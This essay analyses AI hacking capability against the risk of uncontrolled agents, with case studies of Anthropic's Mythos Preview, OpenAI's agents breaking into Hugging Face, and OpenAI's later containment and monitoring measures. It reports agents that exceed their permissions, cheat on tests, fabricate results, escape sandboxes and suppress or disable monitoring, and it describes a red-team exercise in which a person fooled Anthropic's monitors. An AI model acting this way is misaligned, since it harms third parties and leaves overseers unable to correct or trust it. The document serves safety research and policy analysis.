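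Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with its successor, Mythos Preview, the new model produced 181 working exploits. Mythos Preview also gained full control of the target for 21 of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, while no other model using the same software did so for any of them. Anthropic made most of these measurements itself and had an interest in impressive results. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gathered about fifteen hacking benchmarks and also concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in developing exploits.

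Anthropic's stated reasons for restricting the release concerned attackers. In the system card, the technical document it publishes with a new model, Anthropic wrote that the skills useful for defence could also speed up attacks if the model were widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restricted release, warned that such skills would soon spread and could "empower adversaries of the United States and its allies". Anthropic wanted defenders to find and fix flaws first. Cheng and colleagues later called the model's skill at developing exploits one of the main reasons for the restriction.

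Anthropic was also worried about what the model might do by itself, and this worry came earlier. Before letting staff use an early version widely in February, it held a 24-hour review, which it had never done before, to check that the model would not damage the company's internal systems. It did this because of early signs that the model would be very capable in general, not because of hacking skill in particular.

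A separate report considered whether Mythos Preview might exploit or tamper with the systems of organisations using it. Anthropic did not believe the model had dangerous goals of its own. It judged the overall risk from misalignment to be very low, but higher than for earlier models. An early version had posted details of a sandbox escape online without being asked, but Anthropic did not give this as a reason for limiting the release.

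Anthropic reviewed the model before internal use because it worried about the model's own conduct, but it kept the model from the public because it feared attackers would use it. The restriction fits this reading, because Anthropic chose customers by who they were. It started with about 50 partners that build or maintain important software. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to qualifying security professionals. Vetting customers is a sensible way to keep a tool from criminals, but it would do much less to protect against a model that misbehaved while working for a trusted customer.

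Anthropic also wrote that its *Responsible Scaling Policy* did not require the restriction. The policy had no cyber threshold by then, so Anthropic took one of the most prominent precautions against AI hacking outside its main safety framework. Frameworks therefore don't fully show how seriously companies took cyber risk, and the lack of a threshold is weaker evidence of low priority than it first appears.

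Other people mostly saw the decision as a response to misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, expected "chaos" if anyone with a credit card could use the model. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published the same month, urged policymakers to look beyond misuse and ask what such a model would do when given a difficult goal and weak constraints. It also pointed out that an unauthorised user might cause a loss of control, deliberately or by accident. This argument is close to the proxy view and came three months before the Hugging Face intrusion. But it was a criticism of how policymakers were thinking, so it is better evidence that people could already make the connection than that the connection was driving policy.

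### The reasons given at the time

The first table lists the main steps in the rise of cyber risk before the July 2026 intrusion.

| Date | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration names cybersecurity as a special concern | Misuse and control |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework and keeps cyber as one of three tracked categories | Attackers, with loss of control second |
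| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice requires developers to assess cyber offence | Attackers |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 covers AI cyberattacks | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| November 2025 | Anthropic publishes its account of the spying campaign | Attackers |
| December 2025 | OpenAI warns that new models may reach High cyber capability | Attackers |
| February 2026 | *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds growing use of AI in cyberattacks | Attackers |
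| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Attackers |
| May 2026 | Google reports a zero-day exploit probably developed with AI | Attackers |

Three of the nine steps at least partly involve AI systems acting outside human control, and all three came before November 2025. The five steps from then until the intrusion all concern attackers. Fear of uncontrolled agents appeared less often in the reasons given during those months, even though agents were improving quickly and it should have appeared more often if it had been driving the rise.

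The reasons changed after the intrusion, but mainly at OpenAI.

| Date | Step | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | OpenAI draws lessons from the Hugging Face intrusion | Loss of control and attackers |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Loss of control and attackers |
| November 2026 | Google reports exploit_agent | Attackers |
| November 2026 | FBI issues its warning about ARTEX | Attackers |

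Journalists were also starting to combine worries about human misuse with worries about autonomous agents. Otto ended an article about the Russian-speaking hackers by linking their attack to "mounting concern over autonomous AI systems", with Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face intrusion as examples. Of the three, only the Hugging Face intrusion involved agents attacking without instructions. If readers see all three as the same kind of event, later accounts may exaggerate how much fear of uncontrolled agents contributed to the earlier rise.

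Companies' published reasons are not always their real ones, and a company might prefer to talk about criminals than to suggest that its own product could misbehave. That motive is unlikely to explain the Mythos decision, since Anthropic discussed the model's possible misconduct in the same document in which it explained the restriction. It is harder to rule out for OpenAI's December 2025 warning. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's framework had connected High cyber capability to evading OpenAI's controls, so some of its staff clearly had that danger in mind.

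### Autonomy matters to attackers too

One of the main reasons for the concern about misuse was that models could work autonomously for longer. Fouad Matin of OpenAI told Axios in December 2025 that the "forcing function" behind the warning was models' ability to work for long periods. A model that works for hours can try one attack after another until something works. He said a well-defended organisation would catch such an attack "pretty easily", which suggests that the immediate worry was the large number of poorly defended ones.

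At about that time, Irregular thought that weak autonomy was the main obstacle to fully automated attacks. Models could write correct commands and suggest sensible next steps, but they lost track of earlier findings about a network and did not abandon failing plans at the right time. Skilled attackers could supply the missing judgement. As models improved, each attacker would need to supply less of it and could run more attacks.

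A warning about "autonomous" hacking may therefore mean only that criminals will need fewer people. One way to tell is to ask whether the concern would remain if every agent did exactly what its operator wanted. Matin's concern would remain, as would Google's about exploit_agent and part of the case for California's clause on unsupervised attacks. OpenAI's concern about models evading its sandboxes would mostly disappear.

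The rival explanation therefore has to include autonomy. In late 2025, agents began doing most of the work of an intrusion, and an explanation in which AI only helps people write better attack code would leave much of that change unexplained. But the rival explanation doesn't have to include loss of control. This weakens the historical claim, because many of the documents that seem to support that claim describe agents that followed their instructions.

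### What misuse leaves unexplained

OpenAI's treatment of biological risk suggests that its models' growing skill was enough to prompt a warning. In June 2025 OpenAI warned that its models were approaching the High level for biological risk, and the next month it released ChatGPT Agent, which it rated High. Its cyber warning followed the same pattern six months later. Few people expect an uncontrolled agent to produce a biological weapon soon, so OpenAI evidently didn't need to be worried about agents to issue the biological warning.

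Misuse alone can't explain why OpenAI's 2025 framework required protection against misaligned models with High hacking skill. It also doesn't easily explain why California's law left out expert help with hacking, which many criminals want.

These exceptions concern how OpenAI and California defined the danger and what they required developers to do about it. They are weaker evidence of how high either ranked cyber risk, because both also had ordinary reasons to worry about attackers. The overlap between misuse and loss of control may therefore have shaped some precautions well before July 2026 without doing much to raise the priority of cyber risk.

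## How well does hacking skill predict risk from autonomous agents?

Hacking skill alone is a poor predictor of risk from autonomous agents. An agent that can hack may still follow its instructions, and one with wide permissions may do serious harm without hacking anything. Hacking skill is more useful for ruling out certain harms, since an agent that can't exploit software flaws can't use them to escape or spread. The most direct test would compare models' hacking scores with how often they misbehave, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

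### What makes a proxy valid?

A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to measure. A useful hacking score should rise when the risk from agents rises and stay low when that risk is low. It should keep doing so once companies and governments base decisions on it. Many measures then fail because people work to improve the number and neglect what it stood for. Economists call this problem Goodhart's law.

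In an October 2026 review of the evidence for loss of control, Uuk and colleagues cite research showing that scores on many widely used safety tests correlate closely with models' general ability. If hacking scores do too, a mathematics test might predict the risk from autonomous agents just as well.

Different hacking tests can measure different abilities. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI found that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks, but about seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI couldn't tell whether models that failed a simulated attack lacked hacking skill or just couldn't keep to a plan for long enough. Testing both abilities at once is a flaw in a test of hacking, but it may be an advantage in a test of agent risk, since an agent working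 alone would need both.

### Skill and propensity

The table sorts models by how well they hack and how readily they act outside their instructions. "Strong" and "weak" are relative to other models of the time.

| | Rarely oversteps | Often oversteps |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong hacking skill** | GPT-5.2: about as capable as Gemini 3 Pro, but failed less often in simulations of loss of control | OpenAI's research model: broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to cheat on a test |
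| **Weak hacking skill** | Hypothetical: a small model that sorts a shop's emails and stops when it meets a restriction | Qwen3-14B: much weaker at hacking than other models in the same study, but with a similar overall risk score to a more capable one |

The GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-14B cases come from *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. Qwen3-14B's place in the table is an inference from its scores. Its capability score was low but its overall score was not, so it must have scored worse than the more capable model on motives, evading monitors, or both.

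A hacking score can distinguish the rows of this table but not the columns. Using it to predict risk would mean wrongly flagging GPT-5.2 and missing Qwen3-14B. A weak hacker can do less damage, but missing one can still be harmful, depending on what people have given the model access to.

Models can also move between columns without any change in skill, as OpenAI found when it changed one model's instructions and surrounding software. Task difficulty matters too. Wiblin (2026), a podcast presenter, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts at one programming task once METR had made it hard enough. Companies publish much lower rates for their models because most tasks are easier. A propensity score therefore needs to come with a description of the conditions under which it was measured, and a hacking score contains no information about those conditions.

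### What hacking tests leave out

Palisade found that some models broke into nearly every target but never produced a working copy of themselves, so a high hacking score can overstate how close a model is to surviving on its own. Scores from AISI's practice networks should also be read with caution, because the networks are undefended and have no penalty for setting off alerts. An agent that sets off many alerts scores as well as one that nobody would notice.

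Defenders can greatly reduce attacking agents' success. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), researchers added AI agents as defenders to practice networks. Without defenders, attacking agents succeeded 41 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the network. On one group of small networks, the best defensive strategies stopped attackers from capturing any flags, at a cost as low as $1.31 a session. In a 15-machine military scenario, a defender running on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of every machine during a 48-minute session. It did less well in a company scenario, where the attacker still got in but needed three times as long and compromised 45 per cent fewer machines.

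These results matter most for an agent that needs to get into specific systems, such as the servers that hold its own weights. An agent that only needs somewhere to run can skip well-defended networks and look for a poorly defended one.

Tests also let agents start again. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between targets that an attacker can reset or duplicate and targets that keep a record of what the attacker has done. A program copied onto the attacker's own computer is the first kind, and a login page that locks after several wrong passwords is the second. An agent with a 20 per cent chance of success on each attempt has about an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once if it gets ten fresh copies of the target. If its first failure locks it out, its chance stays at 20 per cent.

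Wei and colleagues wrote mainly to warn that standard tests understate the danger from human attackers, who can improve an agent before using it. An attacker might allow the agent more attempts or more steps per attempt, have it rewrite its own instructions or workflow, or train it on its own successful solutions. With eight hours on one H100 processor, these methods raised an open model's score on a set of beginners' hacking exercises by more than 40 per cent relative to its starting level. At the rental prices Palisade reported, that costs about $20 to $32.

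None of the methods required outside help or a stronger model. An uncontrolled agent with some computing power could in principle use them on itself, though it would need practice targets and a reason to prepare. The same test can therefore overstate an agent's chances against a defended network and understate how much its skills could improve.

### Inside the companies that build the agents

An agent working at an AI company may already be on the same network as valuable computers and have permission to use some of them. METR studied this situation at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026 and published its *Frontier Risk Report* in May. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them.

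METR's *Progress Report March* (2026) reports that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

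Wiblin explains the finding in terms of means, motive and opportunity. The means were fairly modest. An agent could obtain about as much computing power as the employee it was working for, set up more agents on it, and hide this from a casual glance. Very little of that is hacking in the usual sense, because most of the agent's access comes from the employee's permissions.

METR found that when ordinary tasks were very hard, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish them, or to look as if they had. In one case that Wiblin describes, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to use a particular older model through an account that turned out to have no credit left. It noted that the scorer checked only the output, searched online for a free model, and used that instead. An agent that runs short of computing power has a similar reason to find more. However, METR knew of no agent that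 had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

METR's evidence about motive included 44 incidents of deliberate misconduct. Agents escaped sandboxes, gave themselves extra permissions, invented results and covered their tracks, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR rated each incident by how far the agent had overstepped and how hard it had tried to avoid detection. The incidents came from companies' publications, private reports to METR and METR's own tests, some of which it had designed to be extremely hard. They are good evidence that agents from several developers behave this way, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

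Evidence about opportunity comes from a three-week exercise in which METR researcher David Rein played the part of a hostile AI model inside Anthropic. METR reports that Rein disabled or fooled the monitoring systems with modest effort. But he could plan in private, whereas monitors can read much of a model's written reasoning. If they had also been reading his notes, they would have caught the plan almost at once. According to Wiblin, Rein estimated that a hostile Claude would give itself away within days, or at most weeks. Anthropic fixed problems as Rein found them.

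Agents were strongest on work that is easy to check, which METR says includes finding software flaws. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Wiblin gives two examples. Rein wrote 16 strategies for getting round Anthropic's monitoring that would work and 16 that would not, and the company's best internal models did barely better than chance at telling them apart. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.7 had four days of internet access and $5,000 to make as much money as it could. It made nothing in any of four runs, which suggests that an autonomous agent would struggle to pay for its own servers.

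This is the clearest evidence that hacking scores can overpredict risk. Wiblin admits he expected models so good at hacking to find it easy to spread through a company's network and stay hidden, but METR concluded that they wouldn't. This may be because hacking usually gives a clear signal of success, as Wei and colleagues point out, while staying hidden gives no signal until the attempt has failed. If training keeps favouring skills with quick feedback, hacking scores will tend to improve faster than the other abilities an uncontrolled agent needs.

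However, METR's findings were reassuring only on the assumption that a company was looking for the problem and treating it as urgent. Two months later, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters before anyone stopped them, even though they made little effort to hide from people. Agents' poor stealth therefore protects a company only to the extent that the company is watching them.

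### The October review of the evidence

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) and strategic deception. Hacking is not one of the eight. *SysAdmin* (2026), a paper on measuring power-seeking, doesn't include hacking among the capabilities it names either, and it treats the propensity to use those capabilities as a separate requirement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes in its own list theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and will do, which is close to one of the weaknesses METR found.

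Three of the reviewers judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, covered all of it, and was likely to apply outside the laboratory. They rated the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", which doesn't mean that they think the risk is small. No study scored well on whether its results would apply in the real world. Uuk and colleagues think responsible researchers may never be able to run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous abilities.

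The review rated the evidence for autonomous replication lower still, as "speculative", because the two studies of it disagreed. That rating no longer reflects what agents can do, because the search for studies ended in August 2025, nine months before Palisade's experiment. The ratings also depend on how strict the scoring is. Stricter scoring would lower the evidence for most properties to speculative, while more generous scoring would raise the evidence for agency and strategic deception to strong.

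Uuk and colleagues recommend analyzing misuse separately from control risk, although they note that tests of some abilities, such as persuasion and replication, are useful for both. The same is true of hacking tests, so a government could use one set for both analyses without assuming that the same score means the same thing in each.

### The November attempt to predict misbehaviour

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* comes closest to testing the measurement claim. Its researchers, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave 13 models 29 tasks and combined the results into one score:

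- Loss-of-control score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Motive includes self-preservation and power-seeking. Capability is the average of three scores, for autonomy, hacking, and knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Evasion includes deception and sabotaging the monitor.

The researchers then ran each of the 13 models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure when the model carried out the harmful action and a monitoring model missed it. The models' overall scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their failure rates, so the scores account for about 71 per cent of the variation in failure rates between models. That is a strong correlation, but with only 13 models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. When the researchers looked at individual scenarios as well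 as models, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

The reported results do not include a correlation between hacking skill alone and failure, but the scores needed to calculate one are already available. Comparing it with the correlation between general ability test scores and failure would help considerably to settle whether hacking deserves special attention.

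The formula gives hacking a small role. Suppose a model scores 0.6 for autonomy, 0.6 for weapons knowledge and 0.3 for hacking, giving it a capability score of 0.5. Doubling the hacking score to 0.6 would raise capability to 0.6 and the overall score by a fifth, while doubling the motive score would double the overall score. But the researchers chose those weights, so this arithmetic doesn't show how much hacking matters in reality.

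Failure rates among the most capable closed models did not follow ability. GPT-5.2 failed less often than Gemini 3 Pro, with the difference mainly in evasion. The researchers also trained one model, Qwen3.5-27B, to correct its worst motives. Its failure rate in the simulations fell from 32 to 25 per cent, a drop of more than a fifth, while its average on five general ability tests barely changed, from 86.2 to 85.7. None of the five tests measured hacking, but there is little reason to think the training changed hacking skill much, so a hacking score would probably have missed the fall in risk.

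Results from three of the Qwen models, which can run with or without extended reasoning, further support the proxy. Turning reasoning on generally made them more capable and also raised their motive scores by 18 to 33 per cent. If the same advances make models better at hacking and more inclined to overstep, hacking scores will partly track that inclination, even though neither causes the other.

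Another problem is that in some of the simulations, the model was instructed to misbehave. In one, a user asked the agent to delete a piece of malware, but its standing instructions were to hide a copy first. An agent that hid the copy was deceiving the user but obeying whoever wrote the instructions, which looks more like misuse than loss of control. The researchers also built the scenarios from the same list of traits they used for the score, so some correlation was to be expected.

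The October and November papers differ on whether models have situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence leaned against it, while the 13 models in the November study averaged 0.71 on tests of it, such as recognising that a monitor was present. The November study used newer models and different tests, and either could explain the gap. The alternatives to hacking scores are therefore also still unsettled as measures.

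### Did events answer the critics of cyber tests?

In early 2025, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argued in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that researchers were treating success on hacking tests as direct evidence of danger. Assessing risk also requires considering how often attackers would use the ability and how much harm they would do with it. Attackers would be more likely to adopt AI if it cut costs, let them attack more victims at once, required less expertise or helped them avoid detection.

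The main example was phishing, which apparently had not been limited by the difficulty of writing the emails. Language models could write convincing scam emails, but the FBI saw no notable increase in phishing reports in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation's phishing count dropped sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also tested three models on 100 technical questions an attacker might ask. The models complied at least 90 per cent of the time and gave correct answers 33 to 55 per cent of the time. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk moderate, because the answers mostly helped people who already had some skill do familiar tasks faster.

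Later evidence of what attackers did answered part of this critique, and it was the kind of evidence that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had asked for. The spies who used Claude in 2025 saved labour and attacked many targets, two of the conditions that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had named. The two had also warned that better models could produce a more worrying combination. Irregular wrote that many people had treated the practical impact of AI hacking as distant or speculative, and that test results and real operations had begun to change that.

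They noted an argument against their own view, which is that broad testing is worthwhile as an early warning because nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become dangerous. This argument looks stronger in hindsight because hacking scores rose steeply in the second half of 2025. But the warning would have been short, since Anthropic detected the spying campaign in September, in the middle of that rise.

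The critique was about human attackers, but it also applies to uncontrolled agents. The questions become whether an agent would use a skill without being told to, and what it could reach if it did, rather than whether criminals would adopt a tool. There is much less evidence on those questions. The Hugging Face intrusion involved models with very strong hacking skills, as the proxy would predict, but we can't tell from a single large case how many equally skilled models behaved well.

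### The case for using hacking scores anyway

The best argument for the proxy is that propensity is hard to measure. When METR assessed the four companies, it gave little weight to existing propensity tests and staged demonstrations, and relied more on real incidents and the incentives that training creates. A model may behave better when it recognises a test, and a small change in its instructions can greatly alter its behaviour. Capability is more stable, and laboratories already have tests for it.

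Those tests can also produce evidence about propensity if somebody examines how the model reached its answer. AISI did this with five leading models and found that all of them tried to cheat on its hacking exercises, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1 per cent. But a test can miss much worse conduct. The agents' scores would not have revealed the July 2026 attacks on real targets, which AISI's security team discovered from unusual data transfers, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

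Capability also sets an upper limit on some harms, since an agent can't do what it lacks the skill to do, whatever its motives. How much protection a low hacking score offers depends on the harm:

| Possible harm | Does weak hacking skill limit it? |
|---|---|
| Escaping a sandbox through a software flaw | Yes |
| Spreading by exploiting flaws in other people's computers | Yes |
| Taking closed weights from a guarded server | Largely, but the agent might persuade an employee to help |
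| Entering systems with passwords that someone left exposed | Only partly |
| Renting servers for copies of an open-weight model | No |
| Sabotaging research with permissions it already has | No |
| Fraud, fake accounts and false reports | No |

The limit covers scenarios in which an agent has to force its way in or out, but not the rogue deployments that METR studied or much of what worries companies handing their research over to AI agents.

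Even where the limit applies, it can change. AISI got better results from a later version of Claude Mythos Preview than from the one it had tested before, although no new model had been released. Cheap improvements like those in the Princeton-led study by Wei and colleagues can also raise a score. Most tests measure one agent at a time, and a group like the one that attacked Hugging Face may be able to do things that none of its members could do in a test.

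It is less clear whether the scores would stay reliable if more decisions depended on them. A developer could lower a model's score by training it to refuse hacking tasks, which might not reduce its willingness to overstep on other work. A model might also hold back deliberately. The November study tested for this by telling models that a score above a certain level would prevent their release, and by checking whether they hid dangerous knowledge when they thought someone was watching. The average result for holding back was low, at 0.18 out of 1, though it varied between models. So far, there is better evidence that models cheat to score higher than their skill deserves.

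## Which precautions work against human attackers, uncontrolled agents or both?

Refusals, customer checks and limited releases work mainly against human attackers. Isolated tests, limits on internet access and the ability to halt a run work mainly against uncontrolled agents. Faster patching, intrusion detection and incident reporting work against both, because they help the targeted organisation whether the attacker is a person or an agent.

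How a company classifies a risk affects which precautions it takes. A company that regards a strong hacking model as a misuse problem will usually limit who can use it. Limiting access would not have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. A company that worries only about its own agents could fully secure its test environment and still sell the finished model to an extortion gang.

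| Precaution | Against human attackers | Against uncontrolled agents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Yes, unless the weights are public | Little | Turns away some defenders |
| Customer checks and staged access | Yes | Little, since a trusted customer's agent can still overstep | Slower access, and staff to do the vetting |
| Isolated tests without live internet | Little | Yes | Engineering work, delays and less realistic tests |
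| Protected weights | Yes, against theft | Yes, against self-exfiltration | Slower research |
| Alignment training | Partly | Yes, but developers can't yet rely on it alone | Research effort and computing power |
| Monitoring and the power to halt a run | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Yes, if the developer hosts the model | Computing power and false alarms |
| Faster patching | Yes | Yes | Staff time and interruptions to working systems |
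| Intrusion detection | Yes | Yes | Staff time and false alarms |
| Incident reporting | Yes | Yes | Embarrassment and possible lawsuits |

### Keeping hacking tools from attackers

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. They also add classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers. Both precautions work when a person asks for something harmful, but an agent that breaks into a server as a shortcut to some other goal may never have received a harmful request.

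Some blocking systems check an agent's actions as well. OpenAI generally requires employees who use Codex, its coding agent, to run Auto-Review, which assesses risky actions and refers them back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. Such a check can stop both an agent that oversteps and a user with bad intentions, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran without one.

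Developers use customer checks to find out who wants a model and why. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals stronger abilities through a programme called Daybreak, and Anthropic did much the same when it released Claude Mythos Preview in stages. Staged access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. That time may be short, because the best open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at hacking.

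After releasing a model, OpenAI also looks for misuse that its automatic blocks missed. AI agents and human reviewers can compare activity across several accounts, which helps if an attacker has split a job into innocent-looking pieces. They also look for misconduct by the models, so the same investigation can reveal either problem.

### Why limiting release is not enough

Keeping a model from customers does nothing about how its developer trains and tests it. A model in training may already be writing and running code on the company's computers. In its November paper, *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI gives three reasons for controlling research more tightly than public use:

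- The models have not finished their safety training or passed the reviews required for release.
- Researchers sometimes use far more agents at once than a customer would. OpenAI put 10,000 to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.
- Training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks one by one.

A model usually gains more access before its public release. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model in their ordinary work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure. A company that delays a release because it fears attackers may let its staff use the model throughout the delay. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the public would not get Mythos Preview, but its staff had been using an early version since February.

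Company rules cover this period unevenly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from getting around oversight. The *Preparedness Framework* covers the development of models with Critical capability, and in August 2026 OpenAI had to apply that rule to hacking.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

OpenAI rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face intrusion. Sandboxes limit each model's permissions, virtual machines (simulated computers) separate its work from the underlying hardware, and a further boundary cuts whole clusters off from the internet. OpenAI wants the agent to stay contained if any one of these protections fails. It also has teams of its strongest models continually try to escape, so that its engineers can find weaknesses first. OpenAI accepts that a more capable model might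 still break through, according to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

Cutting models off from the internet makes their training and testing less realistic. A model that will search the web on customers' behalf needs to practise doing so, and a stored copy can't reproduce everything on the live web. OpenAI has nevertheless concluded that training frontier models offline is the responsible choice for now.

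Anthropic took a similar step after it discovered that Claude had acted on real websites without permission. It suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations (*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). But some of Claude's unintended actions happened while staff were using it for ordinary work, which the suspension does not cover.

Isolation also has to cover tests run by contractors. In August 2026 Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company made a configuration mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article posted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. That month OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the outside organisations that run its riskier tests.

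Protecting a model's weights, for example by encrypting them, makes them harder for a spy or the model itself to copy. Such copying would be worse than the July intrusion.

Alignment training aims to make a model less likely to overstep. OpenAI is improving the systems that score its models' behaviour during training so that they penalise unsafe shortcuts, and is training models to be more honest about what they have done. Changing the training makes sense if OpenAI is correct that earlier training rewarded the behaviour seen in July. Better alignment would also help customers, whose agents can't do much work inside a sealed sandbox. But OpenAI says that alignment alone is not yet reliable enough to prevent harm during research.

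### What OpenAI did about Astra

Immediately after the July intrusion, OpenAI paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which other kinds of work could resume.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model that was not involved in the intrusion. It paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, strengthened the protection of the model's weights and started monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold.

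On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though its written statement cited the intrusion.

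OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra, so "pause" can overstate what happened. Some training and testing already met the new requirements, and OpenAI moved safety research into the more secure environments first. This made sense because the company needed to study the model to find out whether it was safe. OpenAI later released GPT-6 Astra.

### How quickly can OpenAI stop a model?

OpenAI's new monitoring begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each token. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

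OpenAI aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were then expected to pause the work unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under these targets, an agent could continue for up to about an hour after detection. OpenAI's agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access across several clusters at Hugging Face, so a one-hour limit could have prevented much of the damage.

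An incident on 20 September tested these arrangements. An agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the timing:

| Step | OpenAI's August aim | 20 September |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Within 30 minutes of detection | About 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query |
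| Staff response | Begin checking | 3 minutes after the alert |
| Stop | Within 30 minutes for the most serious alerts, unless it was a false alarm | About 2.5 hours after the alert |

The monitoring worked well, but the run did not stop automatically, which OpenAI had expected it to do, and staff eventually ended it by hand. OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models until 1 October. It added two more independent barriers to the internet and said it would not resume training the model involved.

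OpenAI's *Control Room*, published in November, describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works through the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each researcher building in an off switch. If Control Room fails, frontier research models also stop.

The 35 seconds begin only once a person decides to stop the model or an automatic rule triggers the stop. If staff spent most of September's two and a half hours working out what was happening, a faster switch alone would have saved little time. OpenAI's newer rule, which automatically stops a job when monitoring detects internet access, is therefore at least as important as a faster switch.

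Both measures depend on noticing the problem. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. OpenAI provided some evidence for this in October, when it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

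### The November paper and the missing framework

*Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's lifecycle into three stages: research, use by staff and release to customers. OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring during research. As more people use the model and isolation becomes impractical, OpenAI relies more on alignment and blocking systems. Before moving to the next stage, a model must pass a safety review, which also covers the safeguards.

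OpenAI also wants to work towards safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a risk is under control, already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, says that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It concedes that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour. OpenAI says it will stop training or delay a release if the evidence is inadequate, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason.

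OpenAI still judges whether its own evidence is good enough, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations, including METR, that would assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. The arrangement has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it is a pilot.

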